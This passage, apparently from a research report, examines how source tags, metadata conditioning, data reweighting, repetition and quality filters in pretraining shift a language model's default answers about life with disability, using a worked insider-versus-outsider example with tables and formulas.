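Tagging only outsider text would in principle have the opposite effect and reduce "bad" to 20% by default. But developers would have to tag almost all of it. If they missed a tenth, the untagged pool would contain 90 outsider texts and 100 insider texts, and "bad" would be at 53%.

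A simpler way to change the default is to add the insider tag to the prompt whenever someone asks what life with a disability is like. Adding it would be a bad choice for a question about whether a drug works.

### Control codes and source-aware training

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia, books, product reviews, news and posts from 45 Reddit forums. Each sequence began with a control code for its source or type. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene when the code was for horror and a customer review with a star rating when the code was for reviews.

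Keskar and colleagues pointed out that people could use the codes to produce text typical of different communities without knowing how to imitate those communities. An insider tag would have much the same purpose. But CTRL was always given a code, so there was no untagged default to consider.

Control codes can also work in reverse. By Bayes' rule,

P(code | text) ∝ P(text | code) × P(code)

so the model can estimate which part of its training data a passage most resembles. With insider and outsider tags, a developer could use this to check which group's writing an untagged answer about paralysis is closer to.

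Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims instead to let a model cite the documents it learned from. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a short stage after pretraining that adds an identifier to each document. A reader could then see whether a claim about paralysis came from a hospital or a patient, but the identifier alone would not tell the model how the two differ.

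### Web domains as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web text. Their method, MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, a line with the web domain, such as Wikipedia's, comes before each document.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no label.
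3. When using the model, a person can put a domain before the prompt or leave it out.

In the first stage, the loss is the usual one with the domain c added to the context:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | c, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The training loss includes only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the domain but not to predict it. This works only if the domain comes before the text, whereas source-aware training puts its identifiers after the text.

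The researchers tested models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten sets of questions about knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Billions of tokens | Domain in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | No | 55.7 |
| Standard | 160 | Yes | 55.8 |
| Standard | 240 | No | 56.7 |
| Domains throughout | 160 | No | 50.3 |
| Domains on 90% of documents, mixed with plain text | 160 | No | 56.4 |
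| MeCo | 160 | No | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 | Yes | 57.2 |

MeCo therefore matched standard training with a third less data. The model trained with a domain on every document did badly without one, so the cooldown matters. At other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, the gain was 0.2 to 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of standard training on different data, the average varied by about 0.1 points.

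The choice of domain had a larger effect on some individual tests. On commonsense questions without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain and 53.6% with 4chan's. Putting Wikipedia's domain first also made toxic text several times less likely than in the standard model's unprompted output.

The table's last row lists invented domains whose names suggested quizzes or exam practice, so a label can work without a real source. Likewise, a model given an "insider" tag would be predicting what insiders tend to write, and the tag would not make its response testimony.

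When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7, so the gain in efficiency seems to come from grouping documents by source, whatever the label. A random code for each writer might therefore group a disabled person's posts without revealing the person's name, though users would need a meaningful label to request the insiders' view. Labelling only the most common 0.2% of domains, and marking the others "unknown", reduced the average to 56.4. Labelling rare sources, which would include personal blogs, evidently helps somewhat.

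The efficiency gain has not been easy to reproduce. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried MeCo on another dataset with different testing software and found no improvement over standard training. When they spread the plain text evenly through training, the average score with five worked examples rose from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model matched standard training with 40% less data. Without worked examples, the gain was only 0.2 points.

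Labels for quality and topic didn't speed up training in that study, but topic labels helped steer what the model wrote. In *Beyond URLs*, finer labels of both kinds did help, and the average rose from 46.7 to 47.3. A label that only distinguishes insiders from outsiders is very coarse, so developers should not expect it to reduce the training data needed, though it could still be useful for steering.

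### Why short questions are difficult

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used strings of symbols from artificial grammars because real web text makes it hard to see what a model has inferred about a source. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two versions of each level, which gave 32 combinations. A string's label had five parts, one for the version used at each level.

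During training, half the strings had a label and half had blanks instead. The researchers varied how many parts of the label they revealed. The test strings had no labels, and the model had to complete each one grammatically from its opening symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

| Parts of the label revealed in training | 5 opening symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
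|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With three parts revealed, the model almost always failed on five-symbol prompts but did better than the unlabelled model on prompts of ten or more symbols. Full labels caused the same failure on short prompts and had no clear benefit on long ones.

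Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two steps:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

The sum is over the possible sources. Training with labels makes it easier to learn what each source would write, but gives the model less practice at working out the source from the text. Only a long prompt contains enough evidence to identify the source anyway. After five symbols, classifiers that read the internal state of the models trained with three or five parts identified the rules only about as well as chance.

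The prompt "What is life with quadriplegia like?" names no source. The best prediction of 83% for "bad" is based on a one-in-ten chance that the writer is an insider. A model that relies on tags might misjudge that chance. Its prediction would be 90% if it put the chance at zero and 55% if it put the chance at a half. Tags could therefore unintentionally shift the default answer in either direction.

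A longer prompt would help only if the extra words indicated whose view the user wanted, so a page of formatting instructions would not help. The problem may also be milder in real language. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses scored about the same as the standard model on tests without worked examples, and the models trained with other labels scored at most 0.9 points lower. But those tests had right answers and did not require the model to infer which group was speaking.

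### Labels for conflicting answers

The closest experiment to insider tags labelled text by country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied questions such as when the school year starts, for which "September" is right in the United States but wrong in Australia. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article.

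They then asked 1,700 questions, naming the country in the text before each question rather than in the question itself. Each question appeared with two countries that had different answers, and the researchers counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both.

| Parameters | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

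Most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt, which requires no change to training. Training with tags added 1.7 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger one. Without a country in the prompt, the two versions of a question were identical, so no model could switch.

By analogy, asking "What do paralysed people say about their lives?" might achieve most of what an insider tag could. But an insider tag might help more than the country tags did. A country's name in a news story usually shows where a fact applies, so the country tags mostly repeated information already in the articles. Wang and colleagues found that a label such as "person with impaired vision" led models towards outsiders' imitations, and a tag based on who actually wrote the text could correct that association.

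Tags could not make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, predictions for that continent's news got worse with or without tags. Similarly, if few people with a rare condition have written about it, a model given an insider tag has little text to draw on.

Labelling is feasible for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters whose developers began each training text with labels for its content type, language, domain and source. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without labels, and none of the labels it lists records the writer's relation to the subject.

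Other recent work labels the documents a model retrieves while answering. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tests the effect of swapping the "high" and "low" reliability labels while leaving the evidence and the sources' names unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and searching showed that they treated the labels as signals of reliability. Anyone who controls the labels can therefore influence a model without changing the evidence.

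The proposed defence trains a model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and requires the same verdict both times. This is sensible for checking facts, but it would remove much of the benefit of insider tags, because a model that reached the same conclusion regardless of the tag could not give extra weight to first-hand experience. Without this defence, checking the tags would be the main protection against false ones.

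### Counting observations instead of copies

A tag could also record where a claim came from, so that ten articles about the same survey of physicians would count as one piece of evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to count original observations and ignore relayed copies.

Their prompts posed yes-or-no questions about matters such as the position of a valve. Several sources with stated records of accuracy submitted reports, and the prompt specified whether each report was a new observation or a copy of an earlier one. The correct answer therefore followed from Bayes' rule. The researchers presented the same evidence in several forms and trained the models towards two relations, where z is the log-odds of "yes":

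- z(base + copies) = z(base)
- z(base + copies + new) − z(base + copies) = z(base + new) − z(base)

Copies of a report should not change the answer, and a new observation should count the same however many copies came before it. Training also penalised changes caused only by the order of the reports.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with training on correct answers to individual prompts, using two models with about 4 billion parameters.

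| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | Training on the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Change after eight rounds of copying | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | Error in response to new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4-mini | Change after eight rounds of copying | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The figures are in log-odds. A change of 1.01 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, while a change of 0.09 multiplies or divides them by only 1.09.

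A model could resist copies by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers also compared pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, one a copy and the other a new observation. After ordinary training, the models barely distinguished the two. After training on the relations, the slope relating the models' distinction to the correct one was 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Phi, where 1 is ideal.

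This improves on the training that Schuster and colleagues used to reduce repetition bias, which also made two separate accounts look more like one repeated account. Some of the gain may have come from the extra examples, since the new method used 13 versions of each problem and ordinary training used seven.

The main limitation is that the prompts stated which reports were copies, and the researchers assumed this was correct. Claims on web pages about paralysis often have no stated source. The method also treats every observation as evidence about one fact, such as whether a valve is open, but ten paralysed people who describe their own lives are reporting on ten different lives. Labelling a survey of 1,000 such people as one observation would undervalue it.

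### Deciding who is an insider

Web domains are easy to collect because most web datasets already include them, but they don't identify who wrote the text. Disabled people, their relatives, students and others all post on Reddit. Even a forum for people with spinal cord injuries has posts by worried parents, and a hospital's website may carry a patient's story. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* points out that developers usually discard information about authors when they prepare training data. Keeping usernames would help to group one person's writing, but wouldn't show whether that person is disabled.

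Many insiders never mention their condition, and some mention it in one post but not in the next. Developers could limit the tag to people who state in the text that they have the condition. Bombieri and colleagues selected their Reddit posts this way, but they relied on human checking, which would be impractical at the scale of pretraining.

Automatic labelling is vulnerable to small error rates because outsiders write so much more. Suppose a classifier finds 80 of the 100 insider texts but also wrongly tags 5% of the 900 outsider texts. The insider tag then covers 80 insider texts and 45 outsider texts. If the wrongly tagged texts are as negative as other outsider texts, "bad" has a probability of

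(80 × 0.2 + 45 × 0.9) / 125 = 45%

after the insider tag, instead of 20%. A classifier could reduce its mistakes by tagging only the clearest cases, but the tag would then represent people who write most openly about being disabled.

Guessing from writing style or browsing history would find more insiders, but it would mean inferring and storing people's medical conditions, including those of people who chose not to disclose them. Voluntary labels avoid this privacy problem but over-represent people who are willing to be identified, since someone who fears losing a job or benefits may not volunteer.

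People can also fake insider status. A company selling a treatment could write as a grateful patient, and novelists invent disabled narrators for honest reasons. In Bombieri and colleagues' study, language models wrote cheerful posts in the voice of disabled people. Such posts could end up on the web and pass a simple test for self-disclosure. A disability organisation might vouch for contributors without publishing their names. That would make fakery harder but give the organisation influence over whose accounts count as insider accounts.

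The tag should describe a writer's relation to the subject. A permanent "disabled author" label would be too broad, because first-person authority is narrow. Even "has the condition discussed" can be too broad for a single text. In the earlier example, a man says he enjoys his life and credits a supplement with restoring feeling in his hands. The tag suits his claim about enjoying life better than his claim about the supplement.

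One label can also hide disagreement among insiders. In the example, a fifth of insider texts describe life as bad, but software that always picks the most probable answer might never express that view. More detailed tags could record the condition, its severity and how long the person has had it, but each tag would then cover fewer texts, and a combination such as a rare condition, an age and a town could identify someone. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that careless use of country tags could reinforce stereotypes. An insider tag that always produced the same uplifting story would also reinforce them.

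### An experiment with insider tags

Researchers could adapt the design of *MAPLE* to test insider tags by training models on the same texts with different tags and then varying the tag in the prompt. The texts would describe fictional illnesses, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read elsewhere. For one illness, the training data could include 900 outsider texts and 100 insider texts, keeping the earlier proportions of each that call life with the illness bad. The tags would be random strings, so that their wording had no effect.

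A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give "bad" these probabilities:

| Texts tagged in training | No tag in the prompt | Insider tag | Outsider tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| All, except a random tenth left plain | 83% | 20% | 90% |
| Insider texts only | 90% | 20% | Not trained |
| Outsider texts only | 20% | Not trained | 90% |
| All, with the tags shuffled at random | 83% | 83% | 83% |

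The second row is the most informative. If the untagged answer differed from 83%, tagging would have done more than change how well the model separates the two groups. Testing both short and long prompts would show whether the difference arose because the model had trouble inferring the source, as in the grammar experiment.

Adding other illnesses would test whether the model had learned what insiders wrote about each illness or only that insiders are cheerful. For one illness, insiders would describe a worse life than outsiders expected, as the valuation data suggest for depression, so the insider tag should make answers more negative. For another, there would be no insider texts, so if the insider tag made answers more positive, the model would be applying a stereotype. The texts should also include claims about causes, with the insiders usually wrong, to measure how much the tag harms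 answers to medical questions.

Researchers could then mislabel 5% and 20% of the outsider texts as insider texts to see how much this weakens the separation. They should sample many answers to each question and group them by meaning, since looking only at the most likely answer would hide the minority view. Each version would need several training runs, because a gain as small as the one in *MAPLE* could be due to chance. Finally, they should post-train the models as assistants and repeat the tests, since Gao and colleagues did not study how post-training affects what a model has learned from labels.

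## Giving insider text more weight in training

Source labels help a model keep the insiders' and outsiders' views apart, but in the running example outsiders still supply nine-tenths of the text behind an unlabelled answer. Data reweighting changes that balance by making some training texts count for more. Training then minimises a weighted average of the losses:

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on text i and wᵢ is its weight. Ordinary training gives every text a weight of 1. Nobody appears to have reweighted disabled people's testimony in pretraining, so the evidence comes from studies of languages, mathematics and general web text.

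### How the answer changes with the weight

Of the 900 outsider texts, 810 call life with quadriplegia bad, as do 20 of the 100 insider texts. If every insider text has a weight of w and nothing in the context identifies the speaker, the best prediction is

P(bad) = (810 + 20w) / (900 + 100w)

| Weight of each insider text | Insiders' share of the total weight | "Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 83% |
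| 4 | 31% | 68% |
| 9 | 50% | 55% |
| 12 | 57% | 50% |
| 20 | 69% | 42% |
| 54 | 86% | 30% |

Each further reduction in the probability of "bad" requires a larger increase in weight than the last. The weight needed to reach a probability t is w = 9(0.9 − t)/(t − 0.2), which grows without limit as t approaches 20%. Moving from 30% to 25% would mean raising the weight from 54 to 117. No weight can take "bad" below 20%, the insiders' own figure, so if contented people write less often than others, weighting all insiders equally will not correct for it.

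The formula also assumes that insider texts can't be told apart from outsiders' texts. If 75 of the 100 insider texts make clear early on that the writer is paralysed, only the other 25 offset the outsiders' texts when the model answers a prompt that doesn't identify the writer. A weight of 12 would then reduce "bad" from 88% to 73%, instead of from 83% to 50%.

*Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019) describes a parallel case in speech recognition. The developers of a system for several Indian languages repeated the smaller languages more often in training, partly to make the system less likely to treat an ambiguous recording as the dominant language. When they also gave the system the language of each recording, the extra repetition no longer helped. Likewise, giving insider text more weight can shift the answer to a question that names no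 speaker, but it should make little difference to an answer that already has an insider tag.

### How much repetition a model tolerates

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that multiplying a text's loss by 12 is equivalent to including the text 12 times if each training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small batches, so a heavily weighted text causes a few large changes to the model, while repeated copies cause many small ones.

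In their translation experiments, repetition led to faster learning but also to earlier overfitting, where a model memorises its training texts and gets worse at predicting new ones. With enough training, the two methods reached the same loss. The choice between them matters little for small weights, and with large weights both make the model learn a great deal from very few people.

Li, Xu and colleagues reduced overfitting by repeating text in rare languages heavily at first and then returning to its natural frequency. This works for a language because the model needs to learn it only once. With insider testimony, restoring the original frequencies at the end would probably let the default answer drift back towards 83%, so the method is less suitable.

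Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition when a model's whole training set repeats. They compared each model with others of the same size that had seen only fresh text:

value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of different tokens in the training set, D is the total number the model saw, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss. A value of 1 means repeated text was as useful as fresh text. The second pass had a value between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to 0.5 after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in those trained on 300.

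The arrangement of the copies also mattered. Showing the same text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out, a large increase that developers can easily avoid.

Testimony about disability would be a tiny part of a pretraining set, so most of what the model read between repeats would be fresh. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs, mixing a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with plentiful English web text. The number of repeats is

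r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the scarce source's share of training, D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run and D_target is the number of different tokens in the scarce source. The best value of r rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Fresh text seems to protect a model from overfitting to the scarce source.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also mixed repeated and fresh text but found lower limits. Mathematics did best with about five passes, and Wikipedia, code and medical text with fewer. The harder a source was to predict, the less it could be repeated, with a correlation of −0.94. Personal accounts are varied and probably hard to predict, so by this pattern they could be repeated only a few times. But Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite when they repeated a single source without fresh text.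 Repetition did the most harm with code, the most predictable source, and books showed no harm after 16 passes. Neither study tested personal accounts, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow.

Four or five repeats would lower "bad" in the running example only to 65–68%, and 15 to 20 repeats would lower it to 42–46%. A weight of 54 is far higher than these studies support.

These limits concern how well a model predicts new text of the same kind, not which side it takes in a disagreement. Extra copies might continue to shift the default answer after they have stopped teaching the model anything new. They might also shift it less than the formula predicts, because a memorised text has little loss left to reduce. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of r passes through a text as equal to

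1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes through fresh text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the results. If r₁ were 10, and if the same rule applied to the balance of opinion, a weight of 54 would act like a weight of 11 and leave "bad" at about 52% instead of 30%. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, repetition worked less well for an implausible claim, and a contented life with quadriplegia may look implausible to a model that has mostly read outsiders.

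Finding more text is usually better than repeating the best of it. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and trained models on progressively wider selections. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.80 with only the top 1% of pages as the scarce source and 2.33 with pages from roughly the top 10%. A developer could similarly accept testimony from people whose status as insiders is less certain. But any outsider text selected by mistake also gets the extra weight. The imperfect classifier in the earlier example selected 45 outsider texts along with 80 insider texts. Giving all 125 a weight of 12 would leave "bad" at 61%, instead of the 50% that perfect selection would achieve.

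### The weights that filters already assign

Developers weight training data even when they don't set weights deliberately, because they filter out most of the pages they collect from the web, which gives those pages a weight of 0. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by format in *Organize the Web* and measured how two widely used quality filters changed the proportion of each format. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, while the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

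| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| "About me" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Knowledge articles, as in encyclopedias | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu multiplied the share of knowledge articles by 4.2 and the share of blogs by 0.7, so a blog had about a sixth of the weight of a knowledge article. If every insider text were a blog and every outsider text a knowledge article, FineWeb-Edu would raise "bad" from 83% to 89%, and DCLM would raise it to 86%. Real testimony is not so neatly divided, and a filter may treat blogs about disability differently from other blogs. Still, the calculation shows that an ordinary choice of filter can move the answer by several percentage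 points, even if nobody considered disability when choosing it.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found that filters favoured individuals' writing over the polished prose of organisations, the reverse of what they had expected. They identified the creators of 10.3 million websites from their "about" pages and applied ten filters for quality and for English. The rules used for Gopher, an earlier language model, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals even among pages on the same topic, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

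Some filters removed blogs disproportionately. Lucy and colleagues tested one trained to prefer the kind of page that Wikipedia cites. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they lost 21% of those in a group of blog-like sites. But Gopher's rules removed fewer pages from that group than from most others. The study did not examine disability, but researchers could use its method to compare sites whose creators mention a disability with those of hospitals and charities.

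Word blocklists are cruder. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a training set whose developers had deleted every page containing any word on a list of supposedly offensive terms. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of deleted pages fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned medicine, health or law. The audit counted mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. The list included "sex", so it would have deleted both a paralysed man's account of sex after his injury and a clinic's leaflet on the subject.

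A newer audit suggests that quality filters matter more than blocklists. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned people by name. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, while the two quality filters removed 11% to 45%. This audit did not cover disability either.

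Filtering with toxicity classifiers could still remove insider testimony in particular. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) cites evidence that these classifiers are biased when text mentions disabled people. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial moderation tools relied heavily on words that name groups and often missed implied hostility towards disabled people. A filter with both faults could delete a disabled writer's blunt post while keeping someone else's polite but contemptuous one.

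Outsiders usually cannot calculate how a commercial model's training data was weighted. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filters, and that many recent reports described them only in general terms.

### Ways to increase insiders' share

The simplest method is to sample insider texts more often. Developers of multilingual models commonly set each source's share by temperature sampling:

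pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ nⱼ^(1/τ)

where nᵢ is the size of source i. A temperature, τ, of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values make them more equal. In the running example, a temperature of 5 would give insiders 39% of the sampling and reduce "bad" to 63%. Even an infinite temperature would only give the two groups equal shares, with "bad" at 55%. To go further, a developer would have to decide that insiders should outweigh outsiders.

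Other methods learn the weights. DoReMi, from 2023, trained small models that concentrated on the sources they predicted worst, then used the resulting proportions to train a large one. Wettig and colleagues used a later method, RegMix, training 512 small models on random mixtures of web text, fitting a statistical model to the results and searching for the mixture with the best predicted score. That mixture varied by test, with 16.8% academic writing for MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and 1.9% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

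A method that optimises exam scores won't necessarily give more weight to testimony about paralysis. It would need a relevant target, such as how accurately a model predicts disabled people's own ratings of their lives. Small trial runs can also mislead, because a scarce source repeats less in a short run than in a long one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) proposes shrinking the scarce source in the trial so that it repeats as often as it will at full scale. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, this reduced the error in predicting the scarce source's best share from 0.85 to no more than 0.10.

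Developers could also have a language model paraphrase each insider's account instead of repeating it word for word. Sedova and colleagues mention rephrasing as an alternative to repetition. Chai and Xiong tested a much weaker form of variation, splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. This made results worse with four or fewer passes but substantially better with 16, so paraphrasing might also be worthwhile only at high weights.

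Paraphrasing insider texts adds no new insider accounts, and the paraphrasing model may make the existing ones too cheerful, as the model-written posts were in Bombieri and colleagues' study. Suppose a developer adds 11 paraphrases of each of the 100 insider texts, and the paraphraser makes half of the bleak accounts favourable. "Bad" would then fall to 45% instead of 50%. After a clear insider cue, it would fall from 20% to 11%, so the model would misreport the insider views the developer wanted to preserve. Synthetic text can also introduce other prejudices. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic training text for Indian languages, measured medium to high levels of stereotyping in its Hindi text, with gender bias strongest in stories and imitations of Reddit posts.

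Commissioning new testimony adds witnesses. Each of these approaches would bring "bad" to 50% in the running example, if repetition and paraphrasing worked perfectly:

| Approach | People who contribute | Versions of each account |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the existing accounts | 100 | 12 identical copies |
| Paraphrase the existing accounts | 100 | 1 original and 11 paraphrases |
| Commission 200 more and repeat them all | 300 | 4 identical copies |
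| Commission 1,100 more | 1,200 | 1 original |

The third approach looks the most practical, because four repeats are within the range most of these studies support and 200 accounts of one condition are feasible to collect. Collecting that many for each of hundreds of conditions would be a large project, and some conditions are too rare to supply 200.

Fine-tuning a finished model on the commissioned accounts would need far less text. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports the closest example, which involves detecting hostile language about autistic people. Fine-tuning BERT, a small model, on the AUTALIC dataset raised its F1 score from 0.43 to 0.90. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Four newer models that received only instructions or a few examples scored at most 0.59. Training on relevant examples evidently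 changed the judgements more than prompting did, but recognising insults is a narrower skill than describing people's lives.

Results on repetition in fine-tuning also conflict. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a small set of worked reasoning examples could work better than adding new ones. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss started to rise if a target source was repeated too often. A developer would have to check the model against testimony kept out of training.

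For a related study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), researchers recruited 110 disabled people through the crowdwork site Prolific, matched them to surveys about their own disability communities, and had them annotate ableist language in stories. The researchers used these annotations to judge an AI system's, not to train a model on the participants' lives. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of diversity or disability training, so a similar panel would be a poor sample of disabled people's views on quality of life.

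Instructions to contributors and reviewers can also lead them to remove what makes testimony useful. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project to create post-training data for Indian languages, instructs reviewers to prefer "informative, fact-based responses over emotionally charged or opinionated ones" on sensitive subjects. This preference is reasonable for an encyclopedia entry, but a reviewer who applied it to an account of living with pain would discard much of the evidence.

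### Objections to deliberate weighting

Choosing a weight can amount to choosing the answer, because a developer who wants "bad" at 50%, or at 30%, can read the necessary weight from the table. Defenders of extra weight for insider text can reply that existing filters also weight text, less openly and for reasons unrelated to who knows most about disability. This is a good reply to anyone who regards the unweighted figure as neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular weight.

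A developer could justify the weight better by choosing it before looking at the answer. For example, the earlier correction for copying corresponds to a weight of 45, which puts "bad" at 32%. The assumptions behind that correction were illustrative, so a developer would have a range of defensible weights. The repetition studies also suggest that a developer could not reach a weight of 45 without more testimony.

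Giving insider text more weight can also amplify insiders' views on questions where they have no special knowledge. Suppose that 60 of the 100 insider texts recommend treating paralysis with a supplement that does not work, as do 45 of the 900 outsider texts. Without weighting, 10.5% of the texts recommend it. That share rises to 36% if each insider text has a weight of 12, and to 52% with a weight of 54. The weighting would make the model more accurate about life with paralysis but less accurate about how to treat it.

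Training computes the loss token by token, so a developer could apply the higher weight only to passages about experience. This would answer much of the objection if a classifier could reliably identify those passages. But many sentences mix claims about experience with claims about treatment, as when someone writes that a supplement gave them their life back. Commissioned testimony has an advantage because interviewers can ask about daily life and leave out treatment.

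The objection about propaganda is harder to answer. A government could use the same method to give state media a weight of 12, and a company could do the same for reviews by its own customers. Both could claim to be amplifying people with first-hand knowledge. Refusing to reweight disabled people's testimony would not stop them, since anyone who controls a training set already has this power. But if developers normalize deliberate weighting, misuse becomes easier to defend.

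One safeguard is to give insiders extra weight only for a reason that would still apply if they gave the opposite answer. Their access to their own experience is such a reason. Judging by the valuation data described earlier, applying it consistently would make a model's answers about paralysis more favourable and its answers about depression less favourable. A ministry that gives extra weight only to contented citizens fails this test. Outsiders can check for such failures only if developers publish the weights they give insider text, their reasons, and the model's answers before and after the weighting. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a trend towards publishing less.

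Consent matters more as the weight rises. Lucy and colleagues point out that exclusion from training data is not always a harm, since some writers would rather be left out. Someone who described their bladder problems on a support forum did not agree to have their post count 12 times as much in training a commercial product. Sedova and colleagues link heavy repetition to memorisation, so a high weight could also make a model more likely to reproduce private details. Deleting the text later would not undo what the model had already learned from it.

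Commissioning accounts lets people agree to specific uses in advance and be paid. But payment favors people who need the money and have the time, and contributors may write what they think the buyer wants. Recruiting through clinics and registries as well as crowdwork sites would reduce the selection bias, and paying for time instead of for accepted accounts would reduce the pressure to please the buyer. Interviewers could help people who cannot easily type to take part.
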